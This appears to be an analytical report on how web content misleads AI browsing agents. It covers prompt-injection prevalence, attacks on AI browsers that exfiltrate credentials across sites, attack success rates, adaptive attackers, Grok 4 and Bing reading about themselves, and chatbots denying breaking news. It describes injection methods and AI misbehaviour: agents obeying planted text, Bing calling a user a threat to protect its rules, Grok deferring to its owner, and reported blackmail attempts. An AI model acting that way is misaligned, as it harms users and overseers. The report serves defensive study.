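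The post gives no underlying numbers, so the 32% rise could mean a few dozen extra cases or several thousand. Some of the rise could also come from differences in which pages Common Crawl visited each month. Most of what the Google team found was harmless or crude, with few signs of the advanced techniques security researchers published in 2025. The team still expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents can now do more and attackers can use AI to automate their work. By August, criminals were developing tools for these attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

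### What a change in prevalence does to an earlier test

A test with planted instructions estimates hₖ in the harm formula, which is how often an agent obeys such an instruction after encountering it. These encounters can become more or less frequent as soon as the day after the test.

Suppose an agent visits pages at random from Common Crawl, reads them as plain text and obeys 3.9% of the planted instructions it encounters. It would encounter one about every 124,000 visits and obey one about every 3.2 million. If planted instructions became 32% more common, it would obey one about every 2.4 million visits. The 3.9% test result would still be correct, but any overall rate the developer had calculated from it would be out of date.

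Agents don't visit pages at random, so a count of pages with planted instructions could overstate or understate how often agents encounter them. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer planted instructions among the 10,000 most popular sites, where many visits go. But whoever made the fake Python page used search rankings to draw visitors to it. If that works, the share of visits that go to hostile pages rises while the number of such pages hardly changes. This share can only be measured from a log of the pages agents visited, and the measurement will still miss any planted text that nobody recognised.

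Because planted instructions are rare, an agent can finish an ordinary trial on the live web without incident and the developer will still know almost nothing about how it responds to them. An agent that reads 10,000 random pages has only about an 8% chance of meeting even one planted instruction of the kind in this count. If such instructions became a hundred times more common, the same trial would include about eight, and the earlier clean trial would not predict how the agent would respond.

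The mix of planted instructions can change as well as the number. For example, an agent might obey 0.6% of crude commands to drop its task and 15% of lures that look like part of the task. If lures made up 5% of the planted instructions it met, it would obey 1.3% of all the planted instructions. If their share rose to 20%, it would obey 3.5%, even though its response to each kind hadn't changed. A developer could calculate the new overall rate from the new mix without rerunning the test, but only if they had recorded a separate rate for each kind.

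## Deliberate attacks on AI browsers and what test scores mean

Most of the instructions planted on the public web are crude, and some are jokes. A determined attacker can do much better, because anyone can install the browser victims use and test attacks on it in private. Judging how safe an agent is against such an attacker requires knowing how hard it is to make a prompt injection succeed and what a successful one would let the attacker do.

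### What an injected agent can reach

Ordinary browsers limit what a malicious page can do through the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one origin (roughly, one website) from reading or changing content from another. If a user has a bank account open in one tab and a malicious page in the next, the malicious page cannot see the balance. The policy also applies within a page. Many pages display content from other sites, such as adverts, in embedded frames, and the page and the frame normally cannot read each other's content.

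A browsing agent can bypass this policy because it may be able to read content from several origins and type into any of them. Vardanyan describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave in which a user asked Perplexity's Comet only to summarize a page, and hidden text on the page made Comet fetch a one-time password from the user's email.

For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven AI browsers in late January and early February 2026. They built harmless pages about a fictional Alice and her favourite animals, then asked each agent questions to find out what it could read and do. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, the setting that lets it act on pages.

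| Browser | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages on request | Reads masked passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in logged-in mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
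| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | Asks to switch to Agent Mode | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The first four can read a frame from another site and type into a page. An attacker who took control of one of them through planted text could have it copy something from one site and enter it on another. Claude for Chrome can also run its own code inside a page, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider the most dangerous ability an agent could have.

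They demonstrated data theft only on Atlas. In one version, a page took content from a frame inside it, and in the other, a frame took content from the page around it. The second is more worrying because adverts often appear in frames, whereas sites with private content usually block other sites from embedding them.

The other three browsers refused the simple planted instructions that the researchers tried. This is weak evidence of safety, because the researchers did not try to write sophisticated ones. The Atlas result has a weakness too, because in the researchers' basic test of whether an agent obeys a page, the user tells the agent to do what the page instructs. OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection.

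An attacker may not need to plant an instruction, because Atlas, Gemini and Comet sometimes used facts from earlier pages in later answers. Near the end of the experiments, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice liked, drawing on past pages and conversations. A fake bank page could similarly leave a false phone number in an agent's memory, which the agent might give to the user much later.

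In the four more powerful browsers, protection between sites now depends on the model refusing planted instructions, which is less dependable than a rule the browser always enforces. A separate study, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), also found the browser's own enforcement insufficient. According to the University of Washington, where Roesner and Kohlbrenner work, there is currently no clear way to fix these problems while keeping the browsers' capabilities. Firefox AI Mode, the least risky browser in the study, also had the fewest capabilities. When the user presses a summary button, it sends the model the text of the main page and leaves out the frames.

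### Six agents and one game

LayerX, which sells browser security, published a test in which six agents gave a user's login details to an attacker. The agents were Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The malicious page was designed as a game with its own rules, and the agents treated the theft as part of the game. The login details came from a harmless test file, but the file was in an account the user was signed in to.

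LayerX doesn't say how many attempts it made, so readers can't treat "six out of six" as a success rate. But the result shows that a single idea can work against products from six companies, so an assessor would have been badly wrong to assume that these products would fail independently.

LayerX notified the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported their responses in June 2026, relying on LayerX's account. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas. Anthropic attempted a fix, which LayerX says failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the other three companies never replied. Some of the products had probably changed by the time the public read about the test, and the Atlas result was already out of date.

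### Published attack success rates

Developers usually summarise such tests with an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which planted content makes the agent do what the attacker wants. Some tests instead measure the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts works. The same runs can produce a very low figure by the first method and a high one by the second.

In February 2026 VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only AI developer that publishes detailed numbers. The table shows results for Anthropic's Claude Opus models. Gray Swan is an outside security firm. "Safeguards" are protections added around the model, such as classifiers that check for planted instructions.

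| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's browser test, with an attacker that combines known techniques | 100 per environment | 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with them |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | The same | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | The same | 100 | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
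| Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The first row comes from a security post Anthropic published in November 2025. The Decoder reported the Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5 (in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*), Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6.

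In outside testing by Gray Swan, which also covered Opus 4.5, attacks on models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded up to 92% of the time. Those models are now about a year old, and newer ones resist planted text far better.

The results for Opus 4.6 show how little a score means outside the setting where it was measured. The model withstood 200 attack attempts in a coding environment, but when it worked through a screen, an attack usually succeeded within 200 attempts. If a developer quoted only the coding result, it would be accurate but useless to someone who wanted the agent to book flights.

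The 0% attack success rate for Opus 5 is the most encouraging figure for a browsing agent. But if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence. The sample probably isn't random, because the testers could include only attacks they had thought of, and attackers will look for others.

Newer models have kept these gains. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 also improved.

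### Attackers who try again

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent, so the result of one does not affect the next. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
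| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An agent that resists 99% of attacks will probably fail at least once in a hundred attempts. If the success rate is cut to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of succeeding. This is a serious obstacle if each attempt costs money or risks exposure, but a minor one if a script can make the attempts overnight.

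Real attempts are rarely independent. If they were, a 4.7% success rate on one attempt against Opus 4.5 would imply 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63.0%. The estimate is fairly close at ten attempts but much too high at a hundred, most likely because some scenarios are much harder to break than others.

Suppose attacks succeed on an average of 5% of first attempts. If every scenario has a 5% chance of breaking on each attempt, about 99% of them will have broken after a hundred attempts. If instead 5% of scenarios break every time and the rest never do, the total stays at 5% however often the attacker tries. Real tests fall somewhere in between. As long as the attacker does not learn from failures, differences between scenarios can only bring the result below what the formula predicts from the average.

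An attacker who learns can succeed more often than predicted, because p rises from one attempt to the next. A defender who notices and blocks the attack lowers p again, but may not see attempts that the attacker practices on a private copy of the browser.

Rehearsal is the main reason a low average success rate is weak evidence of safety. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker writes a hundred instructions, of which one always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is 1%. The attacker rehearses, finds the one that works and publishes only that, so every agent that reads the page obeys it. In the harm formula, the chance of harm on a visit to this page is 100%, even though the developer's test score was an accurate average. Limiting the number of attempts would not help, because each victim's agent encounters the instruction only once.

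The number of agents that read a planted instruction also matters. If the instruction works 1% of the time and 10,000 agents read it, the expected number of successes is 100. If many of the agents share a weakness, the successes will come in clusters, but the average over many such attacks will still be 100.

### What an adaptive attacker gains

An adaptive attacker sees how the agent responds and revises the attack. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They used imitations of nine websites, including GitHub, Walmart and YouTube, and gave the attacker 326 possible goals, such as sending an unauthorised message or making an unauthorised purchase. Software checked the state of the site after each run, so the score did not depend on what the agent reported.

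Two automated attackers each made 100 attempts per site against each of eight models, or 7,200 attempts in all. The baseline attacker picked a valid attack at random every time. The other, ANGLER, kept a record of earlier results and used a small language model to rewrite promising attacks. It focused especially on near misses, in which the harmful change had happened but was gone by the end of the run. It had access to the outcome of each run but not to the target model's weights or private reasoning.

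The baseline succeeded in 15.24% of attempts and ANGLER in 20.36%. ANGLER's lead widened as it gathered more results. After 50 attempts per site, it led by 168 successes (713 to 545), and the overall rates imply that the lead grew by about another 200 over the next 50.

The gain varied widely between models. Against GPT-4o, a model from 2024, success rose from 25.4% to 41.2%, which accounts for more than a third of the average improvement. Against Claude Sonnet 5.5 it rose from 8.0% to 15.2%, but against Qwen3.7-Flash only from 16.4% to 17.0%. Against Qwen3-VL the reported rise was from 11.6% to 14.6%, but when Huang and colleagues ran ANGLER two more times, the success rates were 12.1% and 11.0%. The average of the three runs was only one point above the baseline, so differences of a few points for a single model could easily be chance.

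The overall score also combines two very different threats. The attacker planted text in the website in some attempts and added it to the user's instruction in others. The table shows ANGLER's success rates for five of the models.

| Model | Added to the user's instruction | Ordinary page content | Pop-up | Notice or banner | Advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 38.9% | 42.3% | 39.3% | 29.3% |
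| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.8% | 29.6% | 37.9% | 37.4% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.5% | 9.8% | 14.0% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.8% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The author of a web page can use only the attacks in the last four columns. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, nearly all of the overall score comes from the table's first column. (Huang and colleagues give Sonnet's figure in that column as 32.9% elsewhere in the paper, which doesn't change this conclusion.) Treating Sonnet's overall 15.2% as the risk from hostile pages would therefore exaggerate that risk many times over.

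The first column still matters when a user copies text from a page into a request. Sonnet 5.5 did much better than Sonnet 4.5 against planted page content but worse against text in the user's instruction. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the larger model, which resists attacks in web pages better than its predecessor but is more easily misled by text that users paste in. This may be because a model that has learned to follow instructions from its user but not from web pages will also follow instructions in whatever the user pastes.

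The near-zero results are good evidence about this attacker. ANGLER had to choose from a fixed list of goals and attack types, and the model that rewrote its attacks had only 9 billion parameters. A skilled person has far more freedom. The target models, though, ran in a plain research agent without the safeguards of a commercial browser, so commercial browsers might do better.

Attacks also did damage when they failed. The agents completed 61.9% of their users' tasks without an attack, but only 44.4% under ANGLER. They clicked on more than half of the pop-ups, although only 17.1% led to the attacker's goal. An attack success rate doesn't count failed attacks as harmful, though users might if their bookings didn't go through.

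### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Roesner and Kohlbrenner put it more strongly in one passage, describing OpenAI as acknowledging that perfect protection within the model is impossible. "May never" is a weaker claim because it is a forecast that could turn out to be wrong, rather than a proof of impossibility.

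In a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre from the same month, David C is pessimistic because language models have no partition between commands and data. Training can make a model less likely to obey the wrong text, but it does not create that partition.

The best reply is that a model may not need a partition if it learns to recognise who wrote each part of the text. Recent results suggest that models are learning this. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had improved more on prompt injection than on anything else in its agent safety tests, and The Decoder went further, suggesting that the model may have solved the problem for browsers. A developer's own tests deserve some suspicion, but the ANGLER experiment, run by university researchers, found almost no successful page attacks on recent models from two competing companies. The attack success rates of 2025 are no longer typical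 of the best models.

These results show that the best models now resist the kinds of attack that testers know how to write. They do not refute David C., whose structural argument concerns attacks that nobody has written yet. LayerX's game was one such attack until someone thought of it, and Anthropic's first attempt at a fix reportedly failed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic regarded an attack success rate of about 1% in its own browser tests as a meaningful risk. Vardanyan goes further, considering even minimal failure rates unacceptable for agents with access to email or banking.

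No finite test can show that an agent will resist every page anyone could write. A safety case can make a narrower claim, for example that a specified type of attacker, given a set number of attempts, had less than a stated chance of success against this version of the agent. The claim would have to cover the best attack found as well as the average, and it could be outdated as soon as someone published a better attack. For attacks that succeed, the safety case would have to rely on limits outside the model, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue can provide guarantees that training the model cannot.

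## When a model reads about itself: Grok 4 in July 2025

A web page can mislead an agent even if its author wasn't thinking about agents. Journalists and social media users write a lot about well-known AI models, and a model with a search tool can read what they write about it. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, told several users that its surname was Hitler. According to xAI, Grok 4 had searched the web for an answer and found a meme about an earlier version of Grok.

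### From the outbursts to the explanation

Grok answers questions on X, Musk's social network, and can search both X and the web. Czopek (2025) reported for PolitiFact that, over the 4 July weekend, xAI told the version then in use not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July that version praised Hitler in public posts. It also called itself "MechaHitler", according to PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025). *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a letter to Musk, complained that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

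xAI later blamed three lines in the system prompt. One told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which xAI said had made it follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison, who republished this explanation on his blog, also passed on a programmer's objection that other companies' models do not turn racist after a small change to a prompt.

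xAI released Grok 4 on the night of 9 July. Two days later, in *Grok* (2025), Willison described asking it which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict, with a one-word answer only. The log showed Grok 4 searching for Musk's stance, including a search of X limited to Musk's own posts. It answered "Israel". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok 4 ran five searches, ignored the one-word limit and produced a table of arguments for both sides.

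When another user asked the original question, Grok 4 instead searched for its own earlier statements, first in Grok's posts on X and then in press coverage, and gave the opposite answer, "Palestine".

The surname problem surfaced on 13 July. Riley Goodside asked Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, to give its surname and no other text, and it replied "Hitler". Other users got the same result, according to TechIssuesToday (2025).

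On 15 July xAI explained both problems in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Grok 4 has no surname, so when asked for one it searched the internet and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. When users asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that, as xAI's model, it should find out what xAI or Musk had said and align itself with that.

### What outsiders could check

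| Part of the story | What outsiders could see | What rests on xAI's word |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for Musk's views | The searches, in several users' logs | Why the model ran them |
| The surname | The answer, which several users posted | That a web search produced it, and that the search found the meme |
| The repair | The new wording, which xAI published | That the prompt in use matched the published one |

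The searches for Musk's views are well documented. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) lists further examples on abortion, free speech and immigration, but a question about the best type of mango did not trigger such a search. The system prompt that Willison extracted did not mention Musk, and he guessed that the model had connected its own name with xAI, and xAI with Musk, its owner. xAI gave much the same explanation four days later. Nobody has shown how much Musk's posts changed the answers, because that would take many repeated runs with and without the posts.

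The surname explanation is harder to check because Grok 4 Heavy did not show users its searches. The dates favour xAI's account. The "MechaHitler" posts appeared on 8 July and Grok 4 came out the next day, which left almost no time for the meme to enter its training data. However, Grok 4 might have had the same tendency that led the earlier version to use the name, in which case it would not have needed to search. Repeatedly asking the model for its surname with search switched off would have helped to separate the two explanations, but xAI did not mention trying this.

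There is also reason to be careful with xAI's published prompts. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025) that they had never included one of the lines xAI blamed for the July outbursts.

The "Palestine" answer is the clearest case of a model consulting what others had written about it, because the log lists its searches and the news sites they returned. But it was a single run, and the same model can answer the same question differently each time. None of these cases provides a comparison of the same version of a model before and after the pages appeared, because users could not try Grok 4 until the day after the outbursts.

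### How coverage feeds back

If xAI's account is right, the surname answer was part of a feedback loop. A model misbehaves in public, and people write about it. A later model, or the same one, retrieves what they wrote and behaves differently as a result, which gives people something new to write about.

The harm formula treats the share of visits that go to each kind of page as something the model can do little about. Pages about the model are an exception, because its conduct affects how many of them people write. A simple calculation shows when this matters. Let n be the number of later sessions in which the model reads about a given incident, and q the extra chance that reading about it causes another incident that makes the news. On average, each incident then causes R further ones:

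**R = n × q**

If R is below 1 and stays the same from round to round, the series dies out after an average total of 1/(1 − R) incidents. For example, with invented values of 2,000 sessions and a q of 1 in 10,000, R is 0.2 and the average total is 1.25. If q were 1 in 1,000, R would be 2, and incidents would multiply until xAI stepped in or people lost interest. Coverage can also help, since a model that reads about a mistake might avoid repeating it, which would make q negative.

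A developer cannot measure n before release. If xAI had run every test it had on 7 July with live search switched on, Grok 4 would not have found the meme, because nobody had posted it yet. A test on the afternoon of 9 July might have caught it. But no test before the release, however long, could have included the articles about Grok 4 searching for Musk's views, since they exist only because xAI released the model.

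The developer can roughly estimate q by writing false and unflattering articles about the new model and adding them to its search results in a test. If the model adopts a ridiculous name from an invented article, it may well adopt one from a real meme. The estimate would still depend on which falsehoods the testers thought to include, and few would have thought of the surname.

People can also write such pages on purpose. Willison described an example from February 2025, when Grok 3 had just begun searching X to answer prompts. Fabian Stelzer posted an instruction on X with a nonsense word, and Grok then answered a prompt containing only that word with a haiku praising an AI product. The word worked well because no other post contained it. A model's name is harder to use this way because millions of posts contain it, but there may be very few pages that answer an odd question about the model.

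### Bing's chatbot in 2023

Microsoft's Bing chatbot went through a similar loop two years earlier, with each round of coverage giving users new material to show it. Microsoft announced the chatbot on 7 February 2023, and the dates in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024) show how quickly the coverage built up. On 10 February the technology site Ars Technica reported that users had extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions through prompt injection. Four days later, its reporter Benj Edwards wrote that Bing had "lost its mind" when given the earlier article. Harrison Dupré's *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* then described Bing's angry response to Edwards, whom it called "the culprit and the enemy".

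In another case, the chatbot found the material through its own search. Marvin von Hagen, a student, had obtained Bing's hidden instructions and tweeted about them. He then asked Bing for its honest opinion of him, and whether protecting its rules was more important than not harming him. Bing searched for his name and for "Bing Chat", mentioned his tweets, called him a potential threat and said its rules were more important. Willison (2023) reproduced the exchange in *Bing*.

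The facts about von Hagen in this reply came from the web search, but much of the hostility probably came from his question and the hidden system prompt. His question had already set his safety against the chatbot's rules, and Bing described those rules as "confidential and permanent", a phrase that appears in the system prompt.

Grok 4 apparently accepted a joke about itself as true, while Bing made the opposite mistake and rejected accurate reports about itself. According to GeekWire, Bing dismissed as a hoax an Ars Technica report that Bing was vulnerable to prompt injection, although Microsoft reportedly later patched the vulnerability. Bing's leaked instructions told it to search whenever a user wanted information, whatever it already knew, so requiring a model to search evidently does not ensure that it accepts what it finds.

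### What the experiments cover

There is little controlled evidence on whether models act differently after reading about themselves. A good experiment would give an agent the same task with three sets of search results: one describing its own misconduct, one describing the same misconduct by another model, and one on an unrelated subject. The studies from 2025 and 2026 each test something close to this.

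*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reading changes a model's political opinions. Six models answered 51 survey questions before and after reading long political texts or researching a subject on the web. The models were also given tasks in which the choice of tool implied a political position.

| Model | Stated opinion changed after reading | Stated opinion changed after web research | Choice of action changed after web research |
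|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 10.8% |

Some of these changes may be chance, since answers vary between runs anyway. Still, the last two columns suggest that testing an agent only by asking for its opinions can miss changes in the actions it chooses. After web research, GPT-5 almost never changed its stated opinion but changed its choice of action about one time in ten. All of these models are now more than a year old.

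A description of the model itself may have a shallower effect. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on ten open-weight models trained on short reactions to everyday events, written from the viewpoint of someone who believes, for example, that they are incapable. Models trained on that belief answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, on factual questions they had previously got right. The researchers also put a belief into the prompt as a description of the model, which is closer to what happens when an agent reads about itself. The model then preferred questionnaire answers that matched the belief, but the preference almost vanished (from 0.28 to 0.02 on their scale) once the researchers allowed for how closely each answer resembled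 the description. In the trained models, a clear preference remained after the same adjustment. The description in the prompt may therefore have drawn the model towards similar text without giving it a general belief about itself, though that would be enough to produce a wrong surname.

The loop can also run more slowly, when coverage enters the training data of later models. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in invented scenarios. With ordinary web text, the model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI cut this to 31%. Adding stories of misbehaving AI raised it to 51%, and adding stories of well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

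These results don't show that bad press always makes the next model worse. The stories of misbehaviour had no effect on scenarios that the added stories did not cover. After the further training that turns such a model into an assistant, the model trained on those stories did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Anthropic nevertheless believes that internet stories about evil, self-preserving AI were the original source of Claude's blackmail attempts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives*.

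The search firm Graphite has simulated the faster loop, in which models retrieve new pages without retraining. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reports that Graphite asked models questions such as which restaurant in San Francisco is best, turned the answers into articles and supplied these as sources for the next round. The answers began to shift, so a loop through retrieved pages is possible, but restaurant recommendations are weak evidence of how a model would respond to reports of its own misconduct.

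### What xAI's rule repairs

xAI added two rules to Grok 4's system prompt. One requires answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. The other applies when a user asks about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences. It warns that outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted", and tells the model to rely on its own knowledge and avoid searching. xAI later extended the ban on searching with the words "even when asked".

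*GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a third party's copy of the prompt, already contains the identity rule. It also lets Grok ignore a user's demand for a particular format in a political answer, such as the one Willison made. The Decoder reported that xAI was also working on a fix to the model itself.

The rule makes sense for the surname, because strangers on the web know nothing about Grok's name that xAI doesn't, and anyone can post a false answer. xAI can also change a prompt within hours, whereas retraining takes much longer. But the rule works only if the model recognises that a question is about itself, and pages about Grok can turn up in searches about other things. A user who asks for the week's technology news may get an article about Grok's latest scandal.

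The larger problem is that the rule treats a model's behaviour the same way as its name. A model's training ends before its release, so its weights contain no reports of how it behaved afterwards. Suppose a company recalls a browsing agent because it sometimes pays twice for the same order, and a user asks the agent whether it has any known payment problems. If the agent follows a rule like xAI's, it will not search for the recall, even if asked to, and may wrongly reassure the user.

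Models also don't know their own behaviour well enough to make up for this. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how often they would do things such as give in to a user who wrongly contradicts them or break a company's rules. They then compared the predictions with measured behaviour across nine sets of tests, using a correlation in which 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relation.

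| Who made the prediction | Information supplied | Average correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself | Its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model acting as analyst | The same results | 0.28 |

The models' own knowledge was nearly useless for predicting their behaviour, and an outsider with the same test results predicted it better than the model itself. The models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar did not test whether news articles would improve the predictions, and a meme is worse evidence than a set of test results. Still, an agent that answers questions about its faults from its own knowledge will probably understate them.

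A better rule would treat identity and behaviour differently. The developer can state the agent's name, maker and values in the system prompt, and tell it never to take these from a web page. For faults, recalls and security problems, the agent should be allowed to search, and should report what it finds as a claim with a named source. A developer can test this before release by giving the agent invented articles and checking that it describes a reported fault accurately without imitating it.

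The developer could also keep an official list of known faults for the agent to consult. This would protect users from hoaxes, but the agent would still need outside sources for faults that the developer has missed or disputes. Perplexity, for example, took no action when LayerX reported that Comet had leaked login details, so Comet would need a source other than Perplexity to answer a user who asked about that risk.

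## When the world has changed since training: the capture of Maduro and other news

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, Wired asked several chatbots why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. None of them could have learned the answer in training, so they had to get it from the web, where news organisations had already reported the raid.

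### Wired's test

Wired ran the test shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time on the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and on Perplexity's search service. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces two of the answers. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", said Maduro was still in power, and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity said that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025".

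Claude first said it knew of no such event, then searched the web and corrected itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Gemini did not get the news wrong either.

A couple of hours after ChatGPT's denial, Marcus got a correct answer and took this as a sign that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, instead concludes that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches. When the centre put Wired's question to ChatGPT on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

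The Tow Center's account seems more likely because it doesn't assume a secret repair. A third possibility is that the search worked better once there were more pages about the raid. A few single answers are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Under any of them, the same model could have given opposite answers to the same question within a day.

### Not searching

Live searches cost money and slow the answer down, so chatbot companies use automatic routing to decide which questions need one. The companies don't disclose how the routing works. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which, according to CJR, led it to use less computing power on the answer. This kind of filter works badly for startling events, because a genuine question about one looks much like a hoax.

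Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much chatbots depend on search. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages and put them to six chatbots. They also ran the chatbots with search switched off on the questions from the US and Canada service, and accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 out of 25 questions a day.

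Without search, the chatbots still answered 51–61% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. Their training data often covered enough of a continuing story for them to guess the latest development. These correct answers make it harder to notice when a chatbot hasn't searched.

To decide well whether to search, a model needs some idea of what it doesn't know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tests how well GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 judge their own knowledge. The researchers first checked whether each model could pick out the right answer about 2,226 facts, then separately asked it whether it knew them. The models' claims poorly predicted what they knew. A model will skip searches it needs if it overclaims, and waste time on unnecessary ones if it underclaims.

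Browsing agents are less exposed to this failure than chatbots because they read the web, but they usually look up only what the task seems to require. Suppose a user had asked an agent on the morning of 3 January to book a hotel in Caracas for the following week. The agent would have searched for hotels, prices and reviews. It might never have checked whether the city was safe to visit, and a hotel's booking page might not have mentioned the raid.

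### Not believing the search

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3. By his account, the model kept answering that it was still 2024. When he showed it news articles, images and search results with the correct date, it replied that he had faked them with AI. He then realised he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, Gemini 3 accepted the date and apologised.

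The model had already seen search results, so it apparently changed its mind because it had found them itself. This is somewhat reasonable, since a user can invent a screenshot more easily than a page of search results. But strangers write the pages that a search returns, and the model has no particular reason to trust them more than it trusts its user.

Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run small businesses, saw a model conclude from mismatched dates that it was in a simulation. The inference is understandable, because tests often replace the live web with a frozen copy (a stored set of pages) whose dates may not fit together. But the real web also looks wrong to a model whose training ended a year earlier. Models have also mistaken the real internet for a simulation during tests. This mistake could be dangerous in an agent with a payment card, because a model that thinks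 the money is imaginary has less reason to be careful with it.

Suzgun and colleagues had three AI judges sort all 1,497 wrong answers by cause to see how often a model found the right evidence and then rejected it.

| Cause of the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant enough | 38.8% |
| It found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer was in the wrong format | 9.2% |
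| The model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
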